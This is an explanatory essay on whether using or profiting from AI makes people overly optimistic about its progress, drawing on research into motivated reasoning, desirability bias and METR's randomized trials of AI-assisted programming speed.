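# Does using or profiting from AI make people too optimistic about it? The "hopium effect" and motivated belief about AI progress

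## What does the claim say, and what would count as evidence for it?

The "hopium effect" is an informal name for the suspicion that using artificial intelligence, depending on it or earning money from it makes people too optimistic about what it can do and how fast it will improve. Nobody has established that such an effect exists. The suspicion still matters because the people who know AI best tend to use it most, and many of them work for the companies that sell it. If use and profit distort their judgement, some of the best-informed forecasts of AI progress are skewed. Otherwise, people who dismiss those forecasts as hopium are ignoring informed opinion.

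Andrej Karpathy, who co-founded OpenAI and once directed AI at Tesla, is a good test case because he has talked publicly about how fast AI will improve both before and after he handed his coding over to it. In October 2025 he said artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a system that can do most intellectual work as well as people) was at least a decade away. He also said AI "agents", programs that carry out long jobs with little supervision, were far from reliable, as Roytburg reported in *Did an OpenAI cofounder just pop the AI bubble?* (2025). In December he noticed that he was delegating 80% of his code to an agent and writing 20% himself, the reverse of his earlier split. By March 2026 he said he had hardly typed a line of code since, and Ma (2026), in *OpenAI cofounder says he hasn't written a line of code in months*, quotes him describing a "state of psychosis" as he tried to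 work out what was possible. In May he joined the AI company Anthropic to help train its models, according to Axios' *OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy joins Anthropic* (2026).

Using the tool may have made him too optimistic, or the tools may have improved a great deal that winter and he was well placed to notice. Since May he has also had a stake, meaning something to gain or lose if a claim about AI proves true or if people believe it. It isn't clear that his forecast changed, because Ma's account of the March interview contains no new date for AGI, and a person can be impressed by today's tools without changing their mind about the next ten years.

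### Where the word comes from

"Hopium" joins "hope" to "opium". Word Histories' *‘hopium’* traces it to February 1864, when the London paper *Fun* named "Hope-ium!" the best drug in the pharmacopoeia, and also cites a Yonkers newspaper of 1873 that asked who did not deal in it "these hard times". The word stayed rare until 2008, when critics of Barack Obama used it against the "Hope" of his presidential campaign. Grammarphobia's *Are ‘hopium’ and ‘copium’ nope-iums?* quotes the Collins dictionary's definition of hopium as a substance that people with "an unrealistically optimistic outlook" have supposedly swallowed. Before anyone applied the word to AI, investors were using it for people who hold on to failing investments out of false hope, a use that Know Your Meme records.

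The related word "copium" combines "cope" and "opium". Merriam-Webster's *copium* defines it as denial or rationalization in the face of defeat. According to the same entry, various people probably coined it independently in the 2000s, and in July 2019 it appeared in a meme of a cartoon frog inhaling it from a tank. In arguments about AI, a shareholder who expects genius-level AI by spring might be accused of hopium, and an illustrator who insists that software will never draw properly might be accused of copium. Both words are taunts that use a feeling to explain a belief and assume the belief is false, which needs proof.

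Searches of the web, news sites, Wikipedia and the medical database PubMed in early December 2026 found no study of a "hopium effect". Researchers have studied related topics, including wishful thinking and how much time AI actually saves. HIIT's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* describes another, the tendency of AI users to overrate their own performance. But people can overrate their own AI-assisted work without being too optimistic about AI progress.

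### Four claims in one

The suspicion bundles together at least four claims, and evidence for one can leave the others untouched.

| Claim | What would support it | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Using AI inflates belief in its present usefulness | People overestimate what AI adds, against a clock or an independent grader, and the overestimate grows once they start using it | Users' estimates match the measurements, or use shrinks the overestimate |
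| Using AI inflates the expected pace of progress | People whom researchers assign at random to use AI come to predict faster progress than people who go without, and they overshoot what then happens | Both groups predict alike, or the users predict more and turn out right |
| Profiting from AI inflates either belief | People with money or a career in AI overestimate more than equally informed people with no stake, even in private | Equally informed people agree whatever their stake, or those with a stake prove no more prone to overestimate |
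| Feeling threatened by AI distorts belief, upwards or downwards | Threatened people err in a direction that researchers predicted beforehand, and equally informed people who feel safe do not | Both groups make the same errors |

Belief in present usefulness is the easiest of these to test, because researchers can time how long tasks take. But people may overrate AI before they use it. In *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt this one will do* (2023), researchers gave people a letter-recognition task and a sham AI to help with it. Participants expected to do better with the sham switched on, even when the researchers had described the system in negative terms. Snyder, in *Placebo effect shapes how we see AI*, reports more broadly that what people think of AI beforehand shapes their experience of using it. An overestimate among users is therefore evidence that use makes people too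 optimistic only if it is larger than the overestimate they started with.

Users also cannot settle the matter by introspection. In *Agent Psychosis* (January 2026), the programmer Armin Ronacher described two months of compulsive prompting. He felt productive throughout and built many tools that he felt great about but then mostly did not use. He still thinks agents are "a huge productivity boost", which is consistent with this experience because a real gain can feel larger than it is.

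For the pace of progress, both halves of the test in the table matter, and people who allege hopium usually skip the second. Even if AI users predict faster progress than other people do, their predictions may not be too high. Most groups of forecasters recently expected too little progress, as Todd found in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), while the heads of AI companies expected slightly too much.

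A fair test of the claim about profit needs people who know a leading AI company's work as well as its engineers do, but whose salary, shares and reputation don't depend on it. Such people are scarce. Outsiders with no stake usually know less, so simply comparing them with insiders can't separate the effect of having a stake from the effect of knowing more.

The claim about threat has a different weakness, which is that almost any result can be made to fit it. If a translator who fears for her job calls machine translation rubbish, an observer can put that down to denial, and if she says it will wipe out her profession in two years, the observer can put that down to panic. The claim predicts nothing unless somebody states in advance which way a given threat should push belief.

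### Expecting it is not the same as wanting it

"Optimism about AI" can mean progress optimism, the expectation that AI capabilities will grow fast, or outcome optimism, the expectation that the effects will be good. Many people have the first without the second. Axios' *The three realities of AI* (2026) sorts the public into "power users", who run AI agents around the clock, "doubters", who still think of AI as glitchy chatbots, and "resisters", who understand AI, think they know where it is headed and want no part of it. Resisters can expect fast progress and dread it.

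Some researchers make this separation in their questions. The Swedish survey *When Will AI Transform Society?* (2025) asked when people expected good and bad AI developments, including medical advances, unemployment, damage to democracy and superintelligent systems that do not share human goals. Its introduction suggests that age might affect how desirable people find AI advances but not when they expect them.

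Even "fast progress" needs defining. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, chart views of AI on two axes, one for taking its transformative potential seriously and one for taking seriously the bottlenecks that slow its effects on society. Their own view is high on both, because they consider advanced AI transformative but expect the pace of change to depend more on people and organisations than on the models. A survey that asks only whether respondents are "optimistic about AI" would combine their views on what AI will be able to do, how soon that will change ordinary life, and whether the change will be good.

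This matters for the hopium charge in particular, because wishful thinking is a poor explanation for a forecast that the forecaster hates. Someone who dreads powerful AI and expects it within three years may be badly wrong, but hope didn't cause the error.

### Mistaken, motivated or selling something

Using AI could make people's forecasts too optimistic even without wishful thinking. According to Dolan (2026), in *Your AI assistant is much more optimistic about the future of AI*, language models such as GPT-4 express much more optimism than people do about the creation of human-level AI, and researchers suggest that steady exposure to that optimism could slowly shift public opinion. If it does, heavy users would gradually come to expect faster progress because they absorb the forecasts of chatbots they consult every day.

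Motivated reasoning means searching for, weighing or interpreting evidence in a way that favours the conclusion one wants, usually without noticing. Better information should correct an honest mistake, but someone who wants a particular conclusion may find reasons to discount that information too. To tell the two apart, an experimenter has to change what people want while holding fixed what they know. Psychologists have done this with topics far from AI.

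A third possibility is that the forecast is a strategic statement, made for its effect on listeners, and the speaker doesn't believe it. In Roytburg's article, Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes AI chips, calls 2025 "the year of AI agents", and Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, predicts that AI will beat almost all humans at almost everything by 2026 or 2027. Both men have customers and investors among their listeners, but they may also believe what they said. Because the quotations are consistent with either explanation, they can't count as evidence that profit has distorted anyone's beliefs.

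Showing that a claim about AI is hype doesn't show whether the speaker believes it. *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures* (2024) defines AI hype as claims about performance or capability that lack empirical or rigorous theoretical support. That standard is sensible for judging a press release, but it covers sincere and cynical claims alike. Private forecasts and bets with real money are better evidence of belief, because people gain little by exaggerating in a private forecast and can lose money by exaggerating in a bet.

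### One correlation, three explanations

In spring 2026 a poster on X wrote that awe at AI is "perfectly correlated with how much you use AI to code". "Perfectly" is a joke, but the pattern is plausible. Karpathy's explanation, in a reply archived on Thread Reader, implies that heavy users are more impressed because they have seen more of what AI can do. He wrote that many people had formed their view of AI from a free version of ChatGPT some time the year before. The dramatic gains since then, he said, had come in programming, mathematics and research, where a computer can check answers automatically, giving developers a clear signal for training models. People who ask a chatbot for advice see little of this progress, while those who pay for the best coding agent watch it finish work that would normally take days.

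Usage figures make that credible. Nearly half of American adults use AI chatbots, most commonly for basic information search. According to Axios' *Haves, have-nots and know-nots* (2026), a little over 50 million of ChatGPT's more than 900 million weekly users pay for it. Only a small fraction of paying users run coding agents. There are still two alternatives to Karpathy's explanation. Using AI may make people too optimistic about it, or people who are already optimistic may be more likely to take it up.

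An invented example shows how little a survey can do to separate them. A firm employs 100 programmers. Each looks at a list of ten jobs that AI cannot yet do and predicts how many it will manage by the end of next year. The 50 who use an AI tool daily predict seven on average, and the 50 who rarely use it predict four. Any of these histories would produce those numbers:

- **Use swayed them.** A year ago everyone predicted four. The firm gave the tool to 50 people at random, its fluency impressed them, and they drifted up to seven. AI goes on to manage four of the jobs.
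- **Optimists chose the tool.** A year ago the 50 future users already predicted seven. The firm offered the tool to everybody, and they were the ones who bothered with it. Nobody changed their mind.
- **Use taught them.** A year ago everyone predicted four. The firm gave the tool to 50 people at random, who watched it do in autumn what it had botched in spring, and they moved up to seven. AI goes on to manage seven.

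In every case, the survey finds that daily users predict AI will manage seven jobs and their colleagues predict four. Asking the same programmers a year earlier would show whether optimists had chosen the tool. Telling persuasion from learning takes longer, because it depends on what AI then does. The useful measure is the signed error, which is the forecast minus the outcome, so a positive value means a person predicted more progress than occurred. If AI manages four jobs, the daily users' error is +3 and their colleagues' is zero. If it manages seven, the users' error is zero and their colleagues' is −3. If it manages six, the errors are +1 and −2, so critics who call the users' optimism "hopium" would be right that using the tool made them too optimistic, but the users' forecast would still be more accurate than their colleagues'.

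Real surveys give a less clear picture. Stack Overflow (2026), a question-and-answer site for programmers, found that 47% of weekly AI users named lack of trust in the results as a barrier to learning with AI, compared with 38% of daily users, so heavier users seemed more trusting. But over time, enthusiasm has fallen as use has grown. The Decoder reports that in the site's 2025 survey of nearly 50,000 developers, the share who used or planned to use AI tools rose from 76% to 84%, while the share with a positive view of them fell from over 70% to 60%. This could be because existing users were disappointed or because many reluctant people started using the tools.

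The newcomers would be an example of a selection effect, a distortion caused when the people or tasks in a study differ from those outside it. Our World in Data points out another in the same surveys. Programmers who visit Stack Overflow often are more likely to see the questionnaire, so the answers may not represent developers in general. If people who quit AI in frustration also stop visiting the site, the average no longer includes their views.

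Once outcomes are known, forecasts can be judged on calibration, which is how well the stated probabilities match what happens. About 80% of the things a well-calibrated forecaster calls 80% likely come true. Ajeya Cotra, who works at the AI-testing organisation METR, has published forecasts precise enough to check in this way. In January 2026 she predicted the length of the software tasks that the best AI would complete about half the time by the end of the year, with length measured by the time a human expert would need. Her middle estimate was 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of less than about 15 and a one-in-five chance of more than about 40. The best model on record then managed about five hours. By early March a new one had reached roughly 12, with an uncertainty range from 5.3 to 66, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, judged her own numbers "much too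 conservative". A year-end result above 24 hours would give her a negative signed error, which is in the opposite direction from hopium. Even a result above 40 would not by itself show bad calibration, because outcomes that a well-calibrated forecaster gives a one-in-five chance should happen about one time in five.

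## How can wanting something to be true change what a person believes?

Wanting something to be true can change what a person believes by affecting which reasons they find for believing it. *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (Kunda, 1990) reviewed several decades of experiments and concluded that people reach the conclusions they want only when they can find reasons that seem good enough to persuade a neutral observer. A person who wants AI to advance quickly therefore can't just decide to believe that it will without such reasons.

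### Building a case for the preferred answer

People who only want to be right tend to look at the evidence more carefully and consider more alternatives. But people who also want a particular answer search their memory for facts and rules that favour it, and may combine these into new theories. A student who hopes to do well at university might remember her good marks more readily than her bad ones, then work out why someone with her personality was bound to succeed. Everything she remembers is true, so her conclusion feels objective, and she doesn't notice that she would have remembered other things if she had wanted a different answer.

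Kunda and two colleagues tested how wanting something to be true affects memory. They led some people to think that introversion was desirable and others to think that extraversion was, then asked them to recall their own past behaviour. Those who wanted to be introverts recalled more introverted behaviour, and recalled it faster. In a related experiment, extraverts who had just learned the benefits of introversion saw themselves as only slightly less extraverted, and still rated themselves as far more extraverted than the introverts did.

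People also judge evidence more harshly when its conclusion is unwelcome. In another of Kunda's experiments, participants read a detailed account of a study on caffeine and a serious disease. Some read that caffeine made the disease worse and others that it slowed its progress. Participants whose own habits looked dangerous according to the study found it less convincing, listed fewer strengths in its methods and rated those methods as less sound. They rated the stronger parts of the method above the weaker ones, so they were still reading carefully. Kunda suspected that trying hard to be accurate might sometimes make a bias worse, since extra effort turns up extra justifications, but nobody had tested that properly at the time.

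Because people need a justification for believing what they hope is true, they keep some hopeful beliefs and give up others. Kunda describes research on sports fans whose team had just lost. If the researcher reminded them of a fluke that might have decided the game, they remained confident that the team would win a rematch. Without a fluke to blame, they became less confident. Similarly, a person who hopes for fast AI progress and watches an AI agent botch a job can often blame an old model or a badly written prompt, and sometimes he will be right.

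### What a pleasant mistake costs

*Mindful Economics* (Bénabou and Tirole, 2016) explains why people keep distorted beliefs even though these lead to bad decisions. It treats beliefs as goods that people consume and invest in. A belief can be comforting, and confidence can help people persevere and convince others. People weigh these benefits against the harm of acting on an error, usually without realising it. To protect a belief, they may avoid finding out the truth, as many people at risk of Huntington's disease do when they refuse a free and accurate test. They may also explain bad news away, or do something that they can later take as proof, like a sick man who insists on strenuous exercise to show that nothing is wrong with him.

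An invented example, much simpler than the economists' model, shows the trade-off between comfort and accuracy. Tomas is a programmer who would love AI to take over the dull half of his job. The evidence supports a 40% chance that today's agent can do that work unattended this Friday, and also a 40% chance that some AI will be doing it by 2040. On either question, he gets $6 worth of comfort for every ten percentage points he adds to his estimate. The cost of error grows with the square of the exaggeration. Being ten points too high about 2040 costs him $1, because it would hardly change how he lives. Being ten points too high about Friday costs him $3, because he is more likely to leave the agent alone and spend his weekend repairing the results.

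| Tomas's belief | Comfort | Cost of error about 2040 | Net gain | Cost of error about Friday | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| 50% | $6 | $1 | $5 | $3 | **$3** |
| 60% | $12 | $4 | $8 | $12 | $0 |
| 70% | $18 | $9 | **$9** | $27 | −$9 |
| 80% | $24 | $16 | $8 | $48 | −$24 |

Tomas does best by putting the probability at 70% for 2040 and 50% for Friday, although the evidence is equally strong for both. If each ten points of exaggeration gives him comfort *c*, and the first ten do him harm *k*, then exaggerating by *x* tens brings a net benefit of *cx* − *kx*². This is greatest when *x* = *c*/(2*k*), so if error does three times as much harm, the best exaggeration is a third as large.

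This is why Bénabou and Tirole expect people to distort a belief most when being wrong would do them little harm. Most people have little to lose if they are wrong about when AI will reach some distant milestone. A student who drops out of medical school because she expects AI to replace doctors has much more to lose, but even she won't suffer the consequences of a mistake until years later.

Comfort is also greater for someone who has put money or a career into an asset that is hard to sell, because they have more to gain from believing in it. Bénabou and Tirole call this pattern stakes-dependent beliefs. If Tomas also held AI shares that he couldn't sell, and they raised the comfort from $6 to $8, his best belief about 2040 would rise to 80%. Intelligence may not protect him, since Bénabou and Tirole cite experiments in which people who scored highest on tests of reflection and numeracy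 were less prone than others to self-serving errors on neutral questions, but more prone to them on charged subjects such as gun control.

### Guesses and probabilities

In 1932, 93% of Franklin Roosevelt's supporters expected him to win the US presidential election, while 73% of Herbert Hoover's supporters expected Hoover to win. This may reflect desirability bias, the tendency to judge an outcome more likely because one wants it. Some voters may also have come to prefer a candidate because they expected him to win, and what people knew about the candidates may have shaped both their preference and their forecast. To separate desirability bias from these other explanations, Krizan and Windschitl (2007), in *The Influence of Outcome Desirability on Optimism*, reviewed only experiments in which researchers varied how desirable an outcome was and participants had no control over it. They found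 17 reports that qualified.

Most of these experiments used games of chance. In one from 1951, children said whether they expected to draw a picture card from a pack. When one card in ten was a picture, almost half expected to draw one if it would win them a point, and none did if it would lose them a point. The gap was smaller among adults in a later version, where 61% expected to draw the marked card when it meant a gain and 48% when it meant a loss. Across 12 samples of adults, the odds of predicting an outcome were 2.26 times as high when people wanted it as when they didn't. At that ratio, if half of a group predicts a card they don't want, about 69% would predict it if they wanted it.

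That is a substantial effect, but it vanished when researchers asked for a probability or a level of confidence instead of a prediction. Across nine samples the average difference was 0.01 standard deviations, and psychologists usually call 0.2 small. In one exception, hungry participants were more confident than others of drawing a card that would win them a hamburger. Krizan and Windschitl's explanation is that people who know half the cards are marked can answer "50%" whatever they hope for, but a yes-or-no question forces them to guess, and they guess the outcome they want. *The desirability bias in predictions* (Windschitl, Smith and colleagues, 2010) later supported this "biased guessing" account with five more experiments. By the same logic, people who answer "yes" when asked whether AI will match human experts by 2030 may be making a hopeful guess about something they think is about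 50% likely.

The evidence was thin for real contests and markets, which are closer to AI forecasting than card games are. Across five experiments, the average effect on stated probabilities was 0.20 standard deviations, but results varied widely. When participants stood to win a lottery ticket if the Dow Jones index moved by a certain amount, their forecasts of the index didn't change. In an experiment that fits Kunda's account better, people stood to win $15 if one of two contestants won a dot-estimation game. Those who judged a contestant's chances straight away showed no bias. Bias appeared only among people who first learned that the contestant they were judging had won the opening round, and they seemed to interpret that result to suit their hopes.

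Krizan and Windschitl also point out that forecasters usually know events will prove them right or wrong, unlike people judging their own character or the quality of an argument. Knowing this may restrain wishful thinking, but it should do so less when a forecast can't be checked until 2040.

### Seventeen weeks of football

A lottery ticket or a $5 prize may be too small to make anyone want something badly. *Hope Over Experience* (Massey, Simmons and Armor, 2011) therefore studied American football fans, who already cared a lot about which team won. Before each week of the 2008 season, the fans predicted the winner and margin of every game that week. They could earn up to $3.50 a week, less a deduction for inaccuracy, and the week's best forecaster won a $50 gift card. The analysis covered the 386 fans who answered in at least 14 of the 17 weeks.

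Fans' favourite teams won exactly half of their games on average, but fans predicted that they would win about 69%. The bias was as strong after four months of results as after four weeks. Over the season, fans got better at predicting which games their team would win, though they still predicted too many wins. The margins they predicted showed no such improvement. Both kinds of prediction were biased, so the bias is hard to explain as fans simply picking their own team when a game seemed even.

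Massey and colleagues tried to rule out other causes. Fans were 19 percentage points more likely to predict a win for a team if it was their favourite, and the gap was still 16 points after they allowed for bookmakers' forecasts, the quality of each team and how well the fan knew it. Fans were also more optimistic in weeks when they wanted the win more. The bias was greatest in close games. When bookmakers gave the teams an even chance, fans picked their own team about 70% of the time.

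The fans may have backed their team out of loyalty, without believing it would win. The researchers admit they can't rule this out, because a fan might give up a few dollars rather than bet against his team. But they argue that loyalty alone wouldn't vary with how much a fan wanted a particular win, or weaken in games with an obvious winner.

### Shocks, losses and things people own

Laboratory experiments on wishful thinking had mostly offered people prizes. *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking* (Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues, 2024) reports five experiments, with 1,714 participants in all, that used threats instead. In the first, people in an Amsterdam laboratory saw a striped patch for 150 milliseconds and said whether it tilted left or right. One tilt, which changed from block to block, carried a one-in-three chance of a mild electric shock. Participants' answers had no effect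 on the shock, so it was best to answer as accurately as possible. They identified the threatening pattern correctly less often than the harmless one. The same gap appeared online when the threat was a loss of money, and with two other visual tasks. It was larger when the patterns were harder to read.

These results complicate the claim that people distort beliefs most when being wrong has few consequences for them. The experimenters varied the reward for a correct answer, in some cases from 5 pence to £10. In the first three experiments, the larger reward made people slower and, by their own account, more focused, but no more accurate and no less wishful. In the fourth, people had up to 40 seconds to judge whether most of 100 dots were red or blue, which was long enough to count them. The larger reward then reduced wishful thinking among those who used it as a reason to work harder and became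 more accurate. Larger rewards for accuracy seem to help when people can do something to get better evidence. A wrong forecast about 2040 has few consequences for the person making it, but the forecast is also very hard to check, and these experiments give more reason to attribute wishful forecasts to the difficulty of checking.

In the fifth experiment, Engelmann and colleagues framed the same kind of monetary outcome as a loss for some people and a gain for others. People facing losses showed wishful thinking, while those facing gains were slightly pessimistic. People who reported more anxiety also showed more wishful thinking, which suggests that wishful thinking helps people calm down. But larger losses made people more anxious without detectably increasing their wishful thinking, so the role of anxiety isn't settled.

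Hartzmark, Hirshman and Imas (2021), in *Ownership, Learning, and Beliefs*, found that owning something made people overreact to both good and bad news about it, rather than making them consistently hopeful. Participants in their online market spent an allowance on three of six goods that all looked identical. Each good had its own fixed chance of rising in price in any round. Over 15 rounds, participants watched the prices and estimated that chance for all six goods, with a bonus for accuracy. For goods they didn't own, they revised their estimates by about as much as required by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. For goods they owned, they became too optimistic after price rises and too pessimistic after falls.

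Hartzmark and colleagues note that this doesn't fit models of motivated belief, in which owners should be more optimistic throughout. They attribute it to attention. When they asked another group only about goods its members did not own, those people overreacted in the same way as owners. There is a similar pattern outside the laboratory. In a large American survey, people who owned shares extrapolated from recent stock market returns about twice as much as people who didn't, although shareholders differ from other people in many ways.

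If AI users and investors behave like these owners, they will overrate AI after an impressive release and underrate it after an embarrassing failure. A survey would then seem to prove or refute the hopium effect depending on which of these had just happened.

### Optimism without a bias

Some findings that look like wishful thinking may come from how researchers measure it. Researchers often ask people whether they are more or less likely than the average person to suffer some misfortune. If the average answer is "less likely", researchers conclude that the group is too optimistic. In 2011 the psychologists Adam Harris and Ulrike Hahn argued that people with perfectly accurate beliefs could produce that result.

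A group can look too optimistic in a survey even when everyone in it is right about their own risk. Suppose that five people in every hundred will catch a disease, and that everybody knows their own fate. The average risk is 5%. Ninety-five people are five percentage points below it and five are ninety-five points above it, so the differences cancel out. But if a questionnaire asks people to compare their risk with the average on a scale from −3, "much less likely", to +3, "much more likely", the ninety-five might tick −1 and the five +3. The average answer would then be −0.8, which looks like optimism. Surveys in which most workers expect AI to take other people's jobs before their own have the same problem, because most workers could be right if the losses fall on a few occupations.

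This objection doesn't affect the football study, which compared forecasts with scores, or experiments that change what people want. But researchers also dispute related evidence that people take in good news about themselves more readily than bad. Bénabou and Tirole make this selective updating central to their account. According to Engelmann and colleagues, critics have since explained some of those findings as ordinary Bayesian updating, and follow-up experiments on news about people's own qualities have given mixed results. Engelmann and colleagues also report a failure to replicate another experiment that Bénabou and Tirole relied on, in which people's price forecasts leaned towards the price that would earn them money.

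A different objection is that people who start with different beliefs can rationally disagree about the same evidence. Suppose an AI company reports that its new model passed a test of whether it can do an accountant's job. Half of all such tests are sound and always right, and the other half are worthless, no better than a coin toss. Before the report, Ana thought it 80% likely that AI could do the job, and Ben thought it 20% likely. By Bayes' rule, Ana should now think there is a 62% chance that the test was sound, and Ben should think there is a 29% chance. Ben can therefore trust the test less than Ana does without him being in denial or her being on hopium. Both should still become more confident that AI can do the job, Ana rising to 92% and Ben to 43%.

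If Ana and Ben then read a second, equally credible report with the opposite conclusion, they should return to their original beliefs. In a well-known 1979 experiment, supporters and opponents of the death penalty read one study favouring each side and ended up further apart, which is harder to reconcile with this simple version of Bayes' rule. But Kunda points out that the researchers had supplied criticisms of both studies, and that after reading just one study, before seeing any criticisms, people on both sides had moved towards its conclusion.

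Kunda tried to separate the effect of wishes from that of prior beliefs in a study where men and women read an article that said caffeine was dangerous for women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine were less convinced than women who consumed little, but only when the article described the danger as serious. Men's own consumption made no difference, although they had presumably heard the same things about caffeine as women had. The shock experiments separate the two effects more clearly, because the threatening tilt kept changing, so a participant's prior beliefs about left and right couldn't explain why she kept missing it.

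### From football and caffeine to AI

In these experiments, wishes influenced beliefs most under conditions that are common in AI. The evidence about AI progress is plentiful and ambiguous, and the same model can solve a hard problem but fail at an easy one. People can therefore justify their view to themselves whether they hope for fast or slow progress.

People who use AI every day get quick, frequent feedback, as football fans do. If they learn as the fans did, experience will make them better at telling which jobs AI can handle, but they will still expect it to succeed too often. A forecaster who names a year for human-level AI gets only one result to learn from, perhaps long after making the forecast.

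What people want from AI is much less clear than what fans want from a game. An engineer may hope that her shares will rise while also worrying that AI will replace her and fearing that it will be dangerous. Researchers can't predict which way her forecast will lean unless they know which feeling is strongest. The results on gains and losses also suggest that the hope of getting rich from AI may distort beliefs less than the fear of losing something, though an investor who already holds AI shares has both the hope and the fear.

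Loyalty can affect what people say about AI, as it does in football. Peters (2026), in *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?*, suggests that some people who call a chatbot conscious are showing support for "techno-optimism" or for an online community, without treating the claim as true in their own thinking. People can also show this support by predicting that superintelligence will arrive very soon.

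The size of these effects doesn't carry over to AI, so we can't use a 20-point bias in predictions of close football games to work out how many years to add to a forecast of AGI. Most of the experiments also concerned events that participants couldn't influence, whereas some people can influence AI. Krizan and Windschitl give the example of a runner whose desire to win makes her train harder, so she is right to rate her chances more highly. Engineers who want AI to improve quickly work to make it happen, so part of the link between their hopes and their forecasts may be equally reasonable. People who only use their products can't justify their optimism this way.

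## Do skilled workers overestimate how much AI speeds them up?

In early 2025 METR, an organisation that tests AI, timed experienced programmers at work and asked them how much AI was speeding them up. Their answers were self-reported speedups, which are users' own estimates of how much faster AI makes their work. The programmers thought AI was saving them time when it was slowing them down. This is an extreme case of a speedup illusion, in which people expect or perceive a larger time saving from AI than the one measured. As of May 2026, METR knew of no other study that had combined a survey and a field experiment on the same people with the same measure.

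### Sixteen programmers and a coin toss

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 developers who help maintain large open-source projects. On average, they had worked on their project for five years, and it contained over a million lines of code. Each developer listed real tasks, such as fixing a bug, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then used a simulated coin toss to decide whether the developer could use AI for each task. Because the developers listed their tasks before the toss, they couldn't save the easy ones for AI.

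The developers completed 246 tasks of about two hours each, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. Most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, running versions of Anthropic's Claude that were among the best models at the time. Before starting, they predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and after the study they believed it had cut it by 20%. In fact, tasks took 19% longer when they could use AI (95% confidence interval: 2% to 39% longer).

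Becker and colleagues estimated the effect by fitting the equation log *T* = *α* + *βA* + *δ* log *F*, where *T* is the time a task took, *A* is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 otherwise, and *F* is the developer's advance estimate of the time without AI. The percentage change in time is *e*^*β* − 1, so a 19% slowdown means that *β* is about 0.17. Random assignment happened to put slightly harder tasks in the AI group, and including *F* corrects for this. Simply comparing average times would have given a slowdown of 34%.

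The slowdown is less certain than the developers' misjudgement of it. Even if AI slowed them by only 2%, the low end of the interval, their belief that it saved them 20% of their time was 22 percentage points too high. METR considered making the misjudgement its headline for this reason, and thought it was more likely than the slowdown to hold in other settings.

People who weren't doing the work overestimated the speedup even more. The researchers described the study in detail to 34 economists and 54 machine-learning specialists and offered them up to $50, or in some cases $100, for an accurate prediction. The economists predicted a 39% time saving and the machine-learning specialists 38%.

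### Why AI cost them time

Becker and colleagues considered 21 possible explanations for the slowdown. They found evidence for five and against six, and the rest remained unclear. Three of the five concern the projects: the developers already knew their code very well, the projects were large and complicated, and the AI lacked unwritten knowledge about them, such as which odd-looking line had to stay for old data to keep working. A fourth is that the AI was unreliable, and developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. One developer spent at least an hour trying to use AI to solve a problem before undoing all the changes and writing the code himself.

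The fifth explanation for the slowdown is over-optimism itself. The developers could choose not to use AI even on tasks where the coin flip allowed it. Someone who cared about speed and noticed that AI was slowing them down would presumably have stopped using it. The developers' mistaken belief that AI was speeding them up may therefore have contributed to the slowdown by keeping them using it.

One possible but unresolved explanation for the slowdown is inexperience with the tools. Developers who had used Cursor before the trial were slowed about as much as those who hadn't. The one developer with more than 50 hours of experience seemed to get about a 25% speedup, but a second developer later told the researchers that he had under-reported his experience, and adding his tasks reduced the speedup to roughly zero. These groups are too small for the comparisons to settle much.

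In an earlier trial, programmers underestimated how much AI helped them. For *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023) hired 95 freelancers in 2022 to write a simple web server, and gave about half of them GitHub Copilot, an AI tool that suggests code. Among those who finished, Copilot users took 71 minutes on average and the others took 161, a reduction of 56%, with a wide confidence interval of 21% to 89%. Copilot users guessed that it had made them 35% more productive. The other group, after watching a one-minute demonstration, guessed that it would have made them 35% more productive too. Most of the researchers worked for Microsoft or its subsidiary GitHub, which sells Copilot, so they had a stake in finding a large speedup, but an automatic timer recorded how long the task took.

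*Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (Lobentanzer, 2026) attributes the difference between the two trials to their tasks. A short, self-contained exercise suits AI much better than a ten-year-old project full of unwritten rules. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (2026), a review of 45 papers and reports, found that the reported effects of coding assistants on productivity are often positive but depend on how researchers measure them.

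### Developers who wouldn't work without AI

By the summer of 2025, programmers were switching to agents that could carry out whole tasks, so METR started a second trial in August. It recruited 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, who worked on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported in February that when the returning developers could use AI, their tasks took 18% less time (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more). The new recruits' tasks took 4% less time (15% less to 9% more).

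METR's follow-up reports "a speedup of -18%" for the original developers, which means that their tasks took 18% less time with AI. The phrase is easy to misread because a negative speedup sounds like a slowdown. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI programming, says that the follow-up left the estimate for these developers "essentially unchanged", when in fact it moved from 19% more time to 18% less. But both intervals in the follow-up include zero, so the data alone don't establish that AI saved anyone time.

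METR thinks AI probably saved more time than it measured, because the trial lost the people and tasks that AI seemed to help most. More developers than before refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably added to the refusals. Of the developers who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One said he avoided submitting jobs that AI could finish in two hours but would take him twenty.

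Suppose Priya has ten tasks that each take her two hours by hand. AI makes no difference to six of them and cuts the other four to half an hour each, so it reduces her total from 20 hours to 14, a saving of 30%. If she leaves two of the four faster tasks out of the trial, it compares 16 hours with 13 and records a saving of 19%. If she leaves out all four, it records no saving.

This argument assumes that Priya knows which tasks AI speeds up. METR's first trial gives some reason to doubt that, because developers there were wrong about whether AI was helping them. A programmer may refuse to work without AI because it makes the job more pleasant, and 69% of the trial's developers kept using Cursor after it ended even though AI had slowed them on average. Still, a programmer is unlikely to imagine a difference as large as two hours versus twenty, and the agents of late 2025 were much more capable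 than the tools in the first trial. METR is probably right about the direction of the bias, but nobody knows how large it is.

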